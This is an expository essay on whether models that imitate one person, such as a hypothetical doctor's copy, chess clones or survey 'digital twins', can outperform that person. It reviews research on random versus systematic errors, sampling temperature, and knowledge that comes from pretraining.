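Models trained on single authors give some idea of how much a model can learn from such a small record. *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (2025) describes eight GPT-2 models, each trained on a different author. The researchers measured how well each model predicted passages held back from training. The model trained on a given author consistently predicted that author's text better than the other models did, so the method identified all eight authors perfectly. It also attributed the disputed fifteenth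 *Oz* book to Thompson, as traditional analyses had done.

The researchers then trained models on texts with some of the information removed. Models trained only on content words, or only on function words (such as "the" and "of"), still learned something about each author's style, but they did not work as well as models trained on the full text. Models trained only on sequences of parts of speech struggled to tell the authors apart. So the models had learned something specific about each author's choice of words.

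That is a real achievement, but it is a test of recognition. A model can predict an author's favourite phrases better than any rival model and still be unable to write a sensible page, let alone follow one of the author's arguments. *Cloning Ideology and Style using Deep Learning* (2022) shows this gap more plainly. Its model worked letter by letter, and in most experiments it predicted text by the author it was trained on better than text by others. The researchers take this as a sign that the model leans towards the author's ideology as well as style, but they concede that it can't handle the meaning of words and only tracks which character is likely to come next. This suggests that the model learned the author's spelling and phrasing, but it doesn't support the claim about ideology.

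A copy of Ana trained from scratch would have a similar problem. If she has recorded 5,000 cases and a disease turns up once in every 2,500, the model has only two examples of how she diagnoses it, while Ana can also draw on her medical education, which isn't in the record.

### A copy of Joe today

Even if Ana's copy matched her perfectly when the engineers finished it, a year later Ana will have read new research and learned from her mistakes, while the copy's parameters will not have changed.

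In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes argues that imitation has a deep limit. He accepts that a language model can imitate a man called Joe as he is today, or as he would be after a month of studying introductory category theory, a branch of mathematics. But he doesn't think it can imitate the process that changes Joe during that month, at least not well enough to imitate someone who spends years building a field of knowledge that is missing from the training data.

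Byrnes's main example is a program learning to play the Atari game *Breakout*. The program plays badly at first and improves over a million rounds of practice, which gradually change its parameters. A second model trains on the whole process to predict the program's next move. Then the engineers freeze the second model's parameters. To continue the imitation, the second model would have to reproduce the effects of millions of parameter changes in another system, using only the temporary calculations it performs on its current input. Byrnes considers this practically impossible. He says the only realistic way to find out where millions of steps of learning lead is to run them, which means running a learning algorithm instead of imitating one.

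He makes an exception for an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power, which could search every possible program and find the one that learns as the person does. The learner that Cohen and colleagues designed could, in principle, have a list of all these programs. So this objection applies to the models that engineers can actually train, not to the mathematics of exact copies.

In the best reply in the discussion below the post, a commenter argues that a language model can write notes, such as where to look first the next time it meets a certain kind of bug. Each step of the model's calculation uses a fixed number of layers, but the model can write down a conclusion and read it back as input, so a long chain of notes could support a long chain of reasoning. The commenter suggests that the stored results of processing those notes could do much the same job as changed parameters, and that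 a model might learn to write explanations that suit its own way of reading. The commenter grants that current models are bad at this.

Byrnes responds by imagining a language model that is trained on text with all linear algebra removed, then given linear algebra textbooks as input. He predicts that it could not build on them. Each concept depends on others that the model also lacks, and since its parameters never change, its own notes would be as incomprehensible to it as the textbooks. A human student makes progress because her brain changes as she works, so a sentence that was gibberish at first can make sense a few weeks later.

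Nobody has done that experiment, as Byrnes says, and both sides rely largely on intuition about what a network can do with fixed parameters. A success by one of today's commercial language models wouldn't settle the question, because developers also train those models with reinforcement learning. The reply about notes seems right for modest kinds of learning, since a copy of Ana could surely keep a list of the ward's new procedures and follow it. Byrnes's position is most plausible when learning requires months of acquiring concepts that build on one another.

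The hospital could also retrain the copy every month on Ana's latest cases. The copy would then follow her progress with a delay, for as long as she kept working and recording. Or the engineers could add a procedure that lets the copy keep learning from its own cases. That might close the gap, but the new skills would come from the added procedure, and imitation would not limit them to Ana's level.

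### An uneven copy

A copy with these weaknesses falls further short of the person on some tasks than on others, and an average score can hide where it fails. Suppose common diseases make up 90% of Ana's cases, and she gets 72% of them right and 52% of the rare ones, for her usual average of 70%. A copy that matches her on the common diseases but guesses blindly on the rare ones scores 67.3%. The ward manager would see a drop of less than three points, although the copy has none of Ana's skill in one case out of ten. Some of its guesses there will be diagnoses that Ana would have dismissed at a glance, so the copy can give answers she never would, even though it scores lower overall.

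## How a copy can beat the person by dropping random errors

An imperfect copy can leave out some of the person's random errors. If Ana misdiagnoses a patient because she slept badly, a copy that doesn't reproduce the effects of bad sleep may diagnose that patient correctly. Psychologists tested this idea on individual people more than fifty years ago, using models with only eleven weights.

### Twenty-nine clinicians and their models

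In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) observed that a clinician "has his days". Boredom, fatigue and illness make him judge the same case differently from day to day, which can only make his judgments less accurate. Goldberg asked whether a model of the clinician could keep his skill without the variation.

Goldberg used data that the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected from seven hospitals and clinics. The data covered 861 psychiatric patients, each with a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis. Each patient had taken the MMPI, a personality questionnaire, which gave a profile of 11 scores. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists looked at every profile and rated how psychotic the patient seemed on an 11-step scale. For each psychologist, Goldberg then calculated a weight for each of the 11 scores, so that the weighted sum came as close as possible to that psychologist's ratings.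 This method, linear regression, is about the simplest form of imitation learning. Goldberg used the true diagnoses only afterwards, to see whether the psychologist or the model did better.

He measured accuracy by the correlation between the ratings and the true diagnoses, which is zero when the two are unrelated and rises towards 1 as they agree more closely. The clinicians averaged .28 and their models .31. As a rough guide, if half the patients were psychotic and a judge labelled half of the patients psychotic, a correlation of .28 would mean being right 64% of the time, and .31 would mean 65.5%.

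That gain is small, but 25 of the 29 models did better than the clinicians they imitated. The best model scored .43, compared with .36 for the clinician it imitated and .39 for the most accurate clinician on the panel.

The advantage also carried over to new patients. Goldberg fitted the models to 86 profiles, a tenth of the cases, and compared them with the clinicians on the other 775. The models did better in 72% of the comparisons. Results varied between hospitals. In one sample of 200 patients, all 29 models beat their clinicians, but in another of 181, the average clinician outscored the average model by .20 to .13.

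### When the model beats the clinician

Goldberg explained these results with a formula from earlier research on judgment, the lens model equation. It requires two regressions on the same 11 scores, one to predict the true diagnoses and one to predict the clinician's ratings. Each regression splits what it predicts into a weighted sum of the scores and a remainder that the weighted sum misses. Four numbers then describe the situation:

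- $R_e$ is the correlation between the true diagnoses and their weighted sum.
- $R_s$ is the correlation between the clinician's ratings and their weighted sum.
- $G$ is the correlation between the two weighted sums.
- $C$ is the correlation between the two remainders.

The clinician's accuracy, $r_a$, is

$$r_a = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

To see why, we can rescale the diagnoses and the ratings so that each has a variance of 1. The weighted sums then have standard deviations $R_e$ and $R_s$, and the remainders have standard deviations $\sqrt{1-R_e^2}$ and $\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$. Regression leaves a remainder that is uncorrelated with every score, so neither remainder is correlated with either weighted sum. The clinician's accuracy can therefore come only from the match between the two sums (the first term) and the match between the two remainders (the second term).

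The model of the clinician outputs the weighted sum and nothing else, so its accuracy is $r_m = G R_e$. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$r_m - r_a = G R_e(1-R_s) - C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

The first term is the model's gain from being perfectly predictable. The clinician's random errors lower $R_s$, which makes this term larger. The second term is the model's loss from discarding the remainder, which may contain real skill, such as noticing that two scores mean more together than separately. The model beats the clinician whenever the gain is larger than the loss.

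Goldberg's averages were $G = .68$, $R_e = .46$, $R_s = .77$ and $C = .08$. These give a gain of $.68 \times .46 \times .23 = .072$ and a loss of $.08 \times .89 \times .64 = .046$. The difference, .026, is close to the .028 that Goldberg found.

A low $R_s$ could mean that the clinician made random errors or that the clinician consistently followed a complicated rule, which a weighted sum would also predict poorly. Goldberg cites ten years of research in which weighted sums predicted judges' decisions about as well as the judges' own reliability would allow. This suggests that most of what the sums failed to predict was random.

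His results for the whole panel fit this explanation. When Goldberg averaged all 29 clinicians' ratings of each patient, the averages correlated .35 with the true diagnoses, while a model of the averages correlated .33. The clinicians' random errors had mostly cancelled out before he fitted the model, raising $R_s$ to .89, so the model had little noise left to remove. It still discarded the part of the averages it couldn't fit, which now contained more skill ($C$ was .13). Averaging also cancels mistakes that one clinician makes consistently and the others don't, so the panel's success doesn't come only from removing random error.

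This kind of model also cannot correct an error that is part of a judge's policy. Goldberg quotes the psychologists Cronbach and Gleser, who warned that if judges misunderstand the value of a piece of information, a model of them will misuse it too.

### Would any sensible weights do?

Goldberg explains the model's advantage by saying that it extracts a clinician's policy from his erratic behaviour. The psychologist Robyn Dawes found the same advantage in study after study but explained it differently in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979).

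Dawes and a colleague, Corrigan, had built linear models that imitated nobody. They fixed only the direction of each score's influence, so that better exam results, for example, always raised a student's predicted grade. They then chose the sizes of the weights at random, 10,000 times for each task. They also tried giving every score the same weight, after putting the scores on a common scale. Dawes gives these average correlations with the truth:

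| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 |
| Students' grades, judged by students in Illinois | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 |
| Students' grades, judged by students in Oregon | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 |
| Values that experimenters assigned to ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 |

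The models of the judges always beat the judges. But random weights did about as well as those models overall, and equal weights did better than the models in all five studies. The exact weights matter little because weighted sums tend to give similar answers when each score counts in the same direction. For example, if $X$ and $Y$ are unrelated scores with the same spread, $X + 2Y$ and $2X + Y$ have a correlation of .80.

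So a clinician's way of balancing the evidence may have contributed almost nothing to his model's success. He knew which way each score pointed, and the statistician decided to add the scores up. Dawes thinks people are generally good at choosing and coding information but bad at combining it. He describes a study by Einhorn in which doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity. Their severity ratings didn't predict how long the patients would live, but a regression on the features they had coded did.

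Consistency still helps on Dawes's account, since a model with random weights always gives the same answer for the same profile. But his account also suggests that Goldberg's models may have improved on the clinicians partly because they were crude, and that a detailed copy of Ana might improve on her less. A weighted sum can't reproduce most of a clinician's habits, even those he follows without fail, while a neural network with enough data could learn many of them, including his consistent mistakes.

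The one published exception that Dawes knew of also suggests that the statistician's choices matter. Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to pick out the 30 of 60 firms that would go bankrupt within three years, using five financial ratios. On average, the officers classified 74% of the firms correctly and models of them classified 72%. Libby found 77% of the officers to be better than their models. Goldberg then reanalysed the data, rescaling ratios that had very lopsided distributions before fitting the models, and found that 72% of the models were better than their officers. The officers' judgments were the same in both analyses. (The ratio of assets to liabilities, used alone, classified 80% of the firms correctly.)

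### The clean-up effect

In the 1990s, computer scientists found similar gains in tasks that require continuous control. They used behavior cloning to imitate people flying simulated aircraft, operating cranes or balancing a pole on a moving cart. Sometimes a clone did better than the person it imitated, which they called the clean-up effect. Bratko's *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill* reports that the effect had occurred "occasionally" in every domain researchers had tried.

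*Improving the Robustness and Encoding Complexity of Behavioural Clones* (Camacho and Brazdil, 2001) compared one pilot, who was also one of the researchers, with clones built from his flying. He flew 90 level left turns in a simulated F-16 while a program recorded the aircraft's state and his actions ten times a second. The researchers built the clones from half the turns and used the other half as a test. During the test turns, the pilot strayed from his target by an average of 0.71 degrees in bank angle, 194 feet per minute in climb rate and 21 feet in altitude. The best clone strayed by 0.4 degrees, 104 feet per minute and 14 feet. Another clone was also steadier than the pilot in bank angle and climb rate but worse at holding altitude, straying by 34 feet.

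*A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) explains how clones can fly more smoothly than the pilots they imitate. It describes an experiment in which three people each flew a simulated plane 30 times, taking off, following a set route and landing. The researchers built a separate autopilot for each person because all three flew differently. The autopilots were decision trees, which choose an action through a series of tests, such as whether the plane's nose is more than 4 degrees above the horizon.

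A decision tree that reproduces every recorded action needs many branches just for the odd ones. Suppose that in level flight a pilot kept the stick centred 97 times and nudged it three times because something distracted her. The full tree might have extra branches for the three nudges. Pruning removes branches like these, so the tree gives the most common action for the whole group, which is to keep the stick centred. Nobody has to label the mistakes, because pruning drops the actions that don't fit a pattern.

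However, Bain and Sammut say they tested the trees in the simulator, pruning more and more until the autopilot could no longer control the plane. So they used flight results to choose how much to prune, which plain imitation doesn't allow. Camacho and Brazdil also built some of their own understanding into their clones. Each clone first checked whether a correction was necessary, then chose its size and waited for it to take effect. Hand-written code supplied the target values. A clone's steady turn therefore comes partly from the researchers' choices, not only from the pilot's record with the noise removed.

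Heavy pruning can also remove much of the person's style. One of Bratko's students trained a program on two recordings of himself doing the pole-balancing task, and pruned it drastically because his actions had been inconsistent. The clone balanced the pole well but switched the direction of the force about five times as often as the student did.

Clones like these were also brittle. Bratko says there was no guarantee of getting a successful clone from a given set of recordings, and that clones typically performed badly when the task changed. According to Bain and Sammut, a clone could fail entirely in a situation outside the range of its training data. Suc and Bratko, in *Problem Decomposition for Behavioural Cloning*, found that clones trained to go straight from situations to actions were often brittle. A clone could therefore fly a familiar turn more smoothly than its pilot but crash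 in an unfamiliar situation that the pilot would have handled.

### Temperature

Models that output probabilities, such as chess and language models, have a setting that can remove random errors more directly. To act, the model has to turn its probabilities into a choice. The most faithful way is to choose each action at random with the probability the model gives it. Temperature, written $\tau$, adjusts those probabilities first. If $p_i$ is the original probability of action $i$, the new one is

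$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

Suppose that for one patient's notes, Ana's copy gives pneumonia a probability of 0.7 and each of the other three diagnoses 0.1. A temperature of 1 leaves these probabilities unchanged. At a temperature of 0.5, the exponent is 2, so 0.7 becomes 0.49 and each 0.1 becomes 0.01. These add up to 0.52, and dividing by that total gives pneumonia about 94% and each of the others about 2%. At a temperature of 0.1, the copy would choose something other than pneumonia about once in 100 million times.

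If pneumonia is correct, the copy is much more accurate than Ana on this case, even though nobody has given it any medical information. Similarly, each of Goldberg's regressions estimated a clinician's average rating for patients with a given profile, which left out the clinician's variation around that average.

This is consistent with the proof that an exact copy gets the same expected score as the person, because a copy of someone who sometimes varies her answers is no longer exact once the temperature is below 1. Each of the copy's actions is still in character, since it is the one Ana would most likely take. But the copy could get 100 such cases right in a row almost every time, whereas Ana, who has a 70% chance of getting each case right, would do so about 3 times in $10^{16}$.

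### Chess models that beat the players they imitate

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) worked out in *Transcendence* when a model can outscore everyone it imitates. They first consider a model that reproduces its training data perfectly at a temperature of 1, where each person is equally likely to have answered any given question. This model can't beat the best person in the data. If one person is right 60% of the time and another 80%, a model that imitates both is right 70% of the time. If the data comes from only one person, the model gets that person's score.

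They then prove that a low enough temperature lets the model beat everyone in the data if, and only if, always choosing its most probable answer would do so. (The temperature formula they print differs from the usual one. At a temperature of 0.5, it would lower the 0.7 in the pneumonia example to about 0.53 instead of raising it to 0.94. The two formulas agree as the temperature approaches zero.)

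One of their proofs concerns a single person. With probability $\rho$ she picks one of the possible answers at random, and otherwise she gives the best answer. If there are four answers and $\rho$ is 0.4, she is right 70% of the time and gives each wrong answer 10% of the time, as in the pneumonia example. A copy of her at a temperature near zero would be right every time. The proof assumes that her errors are random, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test it on anyone.

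The researchers tested chess models, using about a billion games from the website Lichess. They trained separate models on games between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models received each game only as text, without a picture of the board or the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 reached a rating of around 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed the rating of the best players in its training data.

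In games by the weakest group's model, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised Stockfish's estimate of its average chance of winning from 37.8% to just under 40%. The model also chose Stockfish's top move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions, and in some the gain was more than five percentage points. We would expect this pattern if weak players often lose through a single bad blunder and different players blunder in different places.

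Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 1500 model failed to improve because the players it was trained on were too alike. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, those players' choices varied less than those of the weaker groups. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but a player rated 1500 doesn't play like a 2000 player who makes them. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on only three models.

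The models in these experiments learned from many players' games. At a low temperature, such a model effectively takes a majority vote among the players. The vote removes random blunders, but it also removes errors that one player makes every time, as long as most of the others don't make them. If one player always overlooks attacks by knights, the players who notice them outvote him. A model trained only on his games would overlook those attacks at any temperature. So we can't use the rise from 1000 to about 1500 to predict how much a copy of one 1000-rated player would improve, and the gain could be far smaller.

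Low temperature may also have removed some of the models' own errors. The models had to work out the position from text, and they lost the game if they failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. Mistakes of this kind, which the players never made, could account for some of the difference between high and low temperatures.

A test on one player would also be difficult because most positions after about 16 moves occur only once in the record. Nobody can count which move the player would choose most often in such a position, so the model has to estimate it from positions that look similar. Those estimates may be fairly good with a billion games, but they would be much rougher with one player's few thousand.

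Zhang and colleagues also found that several language models answered reading-comprehension questions better at lower temperatures, but those models, too, had learned from many people. The researchers stress that removing errors is not evidence that a model can produce solutions that human experts can't.

### Gains that need more than one person

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways a model can surpass the people it imitates in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, a later paper by some of the same researchers. They tested all three with simulated experts who wrote about an invented world. Each expert held some true beliefs about that world and some false ones.

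One way to drop errors is by majority vote. Abreu and colleagues trained a model on text by 100 experts, each of whom was right about only 20% of the facts. The model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero, where it always gives its most likely answer, but stayed close to 20% at a temperature of 1. The experts hold different false beliefs, so for most facts the true answer is more common than any particular wrong one. But the errors in this experiment look random only across many experts. Each expert repeats the same false beliefs every time, so a model trained on just one of them would have no basis for favoring the truth at any temperature.

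A model can also outscore the experts it imitates if they write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% of the time in the other's. On a test that covers both fields equally, each scores 60%. If each writes 90% of the text in their own field, a model that imitates the mixture gives the specialist's answer to 90% of the questions in each field and the other person's answer to 10%, so it scores 84%, even at a temperature of 1. This doesn't contradict the earlier proof by Zhang and colleagues, which assumed that everyone was equally likely to answer every question. In the experiments, models scored close to 100% with enough specialists, although each specialist knew only 1% or 10% of the facts.

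The third way is to combine facts known by different experts. One expert might know which town a composer was born in, and another might know which country that town is in. The model must then name the country where the composer was born. Abreu and colleagues' model answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing strategy. Varying the wording of the training text raised the score to 37%, and letting the model write down the intermediate step raised it to more than 60%.

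A real person might also fail to connect two things she knows, and a copy might connect them. But the simulated experts could always combine their own facts, so these experiments don't test whether a copy can do this. For a copy of someone like Ana, trained only on her own record, the only gain theory predicts comes from dropping her random errors.

### What Ana's copy would score

Suppose the copy has learned Ana's probabilities perfectly, and she is right in 70% of cases. At a temperature near zero, the copy always gives her most likely diagnosis, so its score depends on what kind of mistakes she makes in the other 30%.

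If all her errors are random, and the right diagnosis is always her most likely one, the copy scores 100%. If they are all systematic, the copy makes every one and scores 70%. If half are systematic, she and the copy both get the same 15% of cases wrong every time, but the copy gets the other 85% right. The table gives two more figures for each scenario, assuming that her random errors are spread evenly across the cases she doesn't always get wrong and across the three wrong diagnoses.

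| | All errors random | Half systematic | All systematic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, or her copy at temperature 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Copy at temperature 0.5 | 94% | 84% | 70% |
| Copy near temperature zero | 100% | 85% | 70% |
| Ana gives the same diagnosis if she sees the case again | 52% | 74% | 100% |

No temperature setting can correct a mistake that Ana makes every time, but a model whose earlier training covered more medicine than she knows might correct it.

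A low temperature can also make the copy worse than Ana. Suppose she is always right in 40% of cases. In the other 60%, she wavers between the right diagnosis and one particular wrong one, and chooses the wrong one very slightly more often. She is right in about 70% of all cases. Her copy near temperature zero gives the wrong diagnosis in every uncertain case, so it is right in only 40% of all cases.

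Whether an error counts as random also depends on what information the copy is given. If Ana makes more mistakes at the end of a night shift and the record doesn't include the time, those mistakes seem random, and a low temperature may remove them. If the record does include the time, a good enough copy could learn to make the same mistakes at five in the morning. Its most likely answer at that hour would be the one she most often gives when exhausted. If that answer is wrong, imitating her more accurately would lower the copy's score.

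The hospital could estimate how much of Ana's judgment is random without knowing the correct diagnoses. It could show her some old cases again after she has forgotten them and count how often she repeats her first answer. Agreement of about 52% would fit the first column of the table, but the hospital would still need some confirmed diagnoses to check whether her most likely answers are right. If she gives the same answer nearly every time, lowering the temperature will hardly change the copy's score.

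## Abilities that come from pretraining and not from the person

Even a mistake that Ana makes every time can disappear from her copy if the engineers start from a pretrained model. Such a model has learned from medical textbooks and many other doctors' case reports, so it may contain the right diagnosis for a disease that she always gets wrong. Nearly every copy of a person today combines a general language model with a little personal data, because one person leaves far too little data to teach a model a language.

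*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations of 1,052 American adults, built partly from interviews that averaged 6,491 words. A model can't learn English grammar or what a mortgage is from a transcript of that length. If the transcript shows that the speaker is, say, a retired nurse who distrusts banks, the model uses what it learned from other people's writing to produce what such a nurse might say.

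Suppose the nurse speaks no Portuguese. If the engineers only write a prompt, the model's parameters don't change, so it keeps its ability to write Portuguese. Fine-tuning on her English emails does change the parameters, but the emails contain no example of her failing to understand Portuguese. Park and colleagues warn that fine-tuning can make a model worse at tasks missing from the new data, but there is no reason to expect this side effect to match the gaps in her knowledge. The copy may well reply fluently to someone who writes to it in Portuguese.

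### How the record and the pretraining combine

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) suggests treating the pretrained model as a prior, a set of probabilities for how a person might answer before we know anything about them. The personal data is evidence that updates those probabilities.

Suppose Ana always mistakes a particular rare disease for a more common one. Suppose also that the pretrained model assigns a 90% probability to her being like most doctors, who diagnose the rare disease correctly 95% of the time and mistake it for the common one the other 5%. It assigns the remaining 10% to her always getting it wrong. If the disease never appears in her record, the copy diagnoses it correctly with probability $0.9 \times 0.95$, or about 86%, although Ana never would.

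One recorded mistake raises the probability that she always gets it wrong from 10% to

$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.05} \approx 69\%,$$

and a second raises it to about 98%. So an ideal learner would pick up her mistake from two examples, and the copy would then repeat it. Real models probably need more.

A copy trained from scratch on Ana's record would have to guess at any disease missing from it. But a copy built on a pretrained model is more likely to answer as a typical well-read doctor would, so it could easily do better than her on those diseases.

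### How much of the person gets through

The newest evidence suggests that many of these copies, which researchers often call "digital twins", are mostly the general model. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could fill in personality questionnaires as a particular person would. Some models received text the person had written, and others received the person's actual personality scores. In many of the tests, the answers stayed close to the population's typical answers or to the model's usual ones. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only to a limited extent. According to the paper, a low average error doesn't show that a model has copied anyone, because a model that gives everyone the typical answer will be nearly right about most people.

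Park and colleagues got better results with much more information about each person. An AI interviewed each participant for about two hours on topics ranging from their childhood to their views on current issues. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire about attitudes and circumstances, took personality tests and played economic games. Two weeks later, they answered the same questions again. In the current version of the study, the researchers instruct Claude Opus 5.5 to imitate the person described in the prompt, and they withhold the answers they want it to predict.

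| Source of the predicted answer | Matches the person's survey answer |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Model given age, race, politics and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Model given a fifth of the interview | 67.1% |
| Model given the whole interview | 69.4% |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

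The personal data matters. With the interview and surveys, the copy's answers matched the real person's 73% of the time and those of a model with no personal information 64% of the time. Using the whole interview instead of basic facts about the person improved the copy, but a fifth of the interview was enough to get nearly three quarters of that improvement.

According to the researchers, an interview states the answer to only about one survey question in ten, but gives the model grounds to infer the answer to about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being enrolled in school probably has no supervisor at work. The model can infer this because it learned in pretraining how students usually live.

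Peng and colleagues ran a harder test of their twins, each a copy of GPT-4.1 with one person's earlier survey answers in its prompt. The answers came from *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of 2,058 Americans' responses to about 500 questions each, collected over four sessions that took an average of 2.42 hours per person in total. Peng and colleagues invited these people back for 19 new studies, on topics from luxury sweaters to political donations, and 1,784 took part. Each person's twin then answered the same new questions.

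The twins scored 0.748 on a measure of how close their answers were to the real ones, where 1 means every answer is identical. Without any personal information, the same model scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. The twins were better at ranking people, such as by who would feel more strongly about something, but the average correlation with the real answers was only 0.20. On average, a twin's answers were closer to those of the model without personal information than to the person's own.

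The twins' answers also varied less than the people's, with a smaller standard deviation on 154 of the 164 questions and other measures. In one case, nearly every twin reported that its father had finished high school and gone no further. Park and colleagues' copies also varied too little. Their spread was 0.87 times the participants', compared with 0.70 for copies based only on demographic facts.

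These studies are compatible because Park and colleagues asked about attitudes and life circumstances, which their interviews and surveys had covered at length, while Peng and colleagues deliberately asked about unfamiliar things. The personal data may also have been inadequate for predicting those answers. When Peng and colleagues trained an ordinary statistical model on up to 650 other participants' answers to the same question, the correlation between its predictions and the real answers stayed below 0.29. The data probably lacked much of what makes a person answer as they do, and the language model filled the gap from its general training.

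### A philosopher and some chess players

The copy of Daniel Dennett had more of its subject's own writing to learn from. *Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023) describes how Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser fine-tuned GPT-3 on Dennett's work, then asked him and the model the same ten philosophical questions. For each question, 425 participants tried to pick Dennett's answer from a set of five, the other four written by the model, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The 25 experts on Dennett succeeded 51% of the time. Participants with no background in philosophy did little better than chance. *From Text to Discovery* (2026) notes that the trained readers' advantage was smaller than anticipated.

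Fine-tuning evidently gave GPT-3 much of Dennett's manner and some of his positions, but the model could write English and had general knowledge before that. The test covered only philosophy, Dennett's own field, so it couldn't reveal any abilities the model had that he lacked.

Tests of models that imitate a single chess player have a similar limitation. In the studies described earlier, McIlroy-Young and colleagues and Tang and colleagues measured how often a model predicted the player's actual move. This measure counts any other move as wrong, whether it was a blunder or a move the player was too weak to find, so it can't distinguish skill beyond the player's from a copying error.

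### Copies that know more than their originals

The surplus ability is more directly visible on questions with a correct answer. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, used six models to build twins from Toubia and colleagues' dataset. In one task, people see an arbitrary number and then estimate how many countries there are in Africa. People's estimates tend to drift towards that number, an effect psychologists call anchoring. The number hardly affected the twins, which often gave the correct answer, 54. Twins based on Qwen 2.5 Max did so 99.95% of the time, and those based on two other models did so 99.32% and 92.95% of the time.

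The twins also lacked many of the participants' biases. The participants had shown 16 known effects in experiments on judgment, and five of the six models reproduced only five to seven of them. In one task, every model always bet on the more likely outcome, which is the best strategy, compared with 30% of people. In another scenario, about 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine because they would rather risk harm by doing nothing than by acting. Zhang and Ma report refusal rates of 0.2% to 9.4% for five of the models.

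DeepSeek V4-Flash did much better and reproduced 11 of the 16 effects. So the choice of model matters, and a future model might reproduce nearly all of them. But this wouldn't prove that the model had learned the biases from the people it was copying, because it could have learned them from textbooks and articles that describe many of these experiments and their usual results.

Peng and colleagues tested people and their AI twins for the default effect, which is the tendency to keep a preselected option. In a well-known scenario about organ donation, the twins showed a strong default effect, but their human counterparts showed none. In a less familiar scenario about green energy, only the people showed the effect. The twins seem to have been reproducing the published findings about organ donation instead of the choices of the people they represented.

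Peng and colleagues found the most striking difference in knowledge when they asked 400 people and their AI twins what various hidden charges were for, such as a hotel's "resort fee" or a landlord's "valet trash fee". Each person answered six questions, choosing from four definitions each time. The people chose the right definition 51.75% of the time and their twins 99.88% of the time, or about three wrong answers in 2,400. Yet the twins' average rating of how fair the fees were was almost identical to the people's (3.27 compared with 3.28 on a seven-point scale), although the people's ratings had twice the spread.

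Low temperature alone can't explain the twins' nearly perfect score. Suppose a model predicted perfectly that people would choose the right definition 52% of the time and each wrong one 16% of the time. At the temperature of 0.7 that Peng and colleagues used, it would choose the right one about 64% of the time. The obvious explanation for the rest of the improvement is that GPT-4.1 had learned what the fees were from other people's writing.

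The twins exceeded the people they imitated in more than factual knowledge. In another of the 19 studies, raters judged the twins' ideas to be more creative than the people's, and the twins also did better on a separate creativity test. The twins chose the best answer to quantitative reasoning questions much more often than the people did. Peng and colleagues conclude that we should think of twins as "hyper-rational, quasi-omniscient" versions of people. Copies of this kind are supposed to answer as the person would, yet on some tests they do far better, which is strong evidence that the person's own scores don't limit theirs.

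The economic games in Park and colleagues' study are weaker evidence. In one game, a player decides how to divide money with another player who has no say, so keeping all of it earns the most. Across the games, the copies' choices were closer to the most profitable ones than people's were. On the study's measure of this tendency, people scored 0.013, copies based on demographic facts scored 0.042, and copies based on interviews and surveys scored 0.043. Keeping the money takes no special ability, so these scores don't show that the copies were more capable. They suggest a narrower conclusion, that detailed personal data can improve a model's predictions of people's stated beliefs without improving its predictions of what they do with money.

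### Instructions to know less

An accurate copy of Ana would lack the knowledge she lacks. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) says that a digital twin should reproduce a person's specific knowledge, opinions and "characteristic gaps". The simplest way to attempt this is to ask the model to imitate the person's gaps.

In their prompt, Peng and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to answer while "accounting for human cognitive limitations, uncertainty, and biases". The prompt also included the person's answers to 85 questions from tests of cognitive ability, so it contained examples of the person's mistakes. The twins still made only about three errors in the study of fees.

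Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, had already found this problem with older models and named it the "hyper-accuracy distortion". They asked language models to simulate people answering ten general-knowledge questions, such as how many bones an adult has. The simulated people differed only in title and surname, such as Ms. Huang or Mr. Wagner, and weren't copies of real individuals. Real people's guesses vary widely. With one of the later GPT-3 models, most of the simulated people gave the exact answer to all ten questions. ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave similar results.

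The researchers ran the models at a temperature of 1, which does not make the most likely answers more frequent. The distortion was greater in larger models and in those trained more heavily to follow instructions and give helpful answers. The models presumably learned the number of bones in pretraining, but the later training may partly explain why they gave it when the prompt called for an ordinary person's guess. The same method did much better when the simulated people had to accept or reject an unfair division of ten dollars. One of the larger models closely matched real people's acceptance rates.

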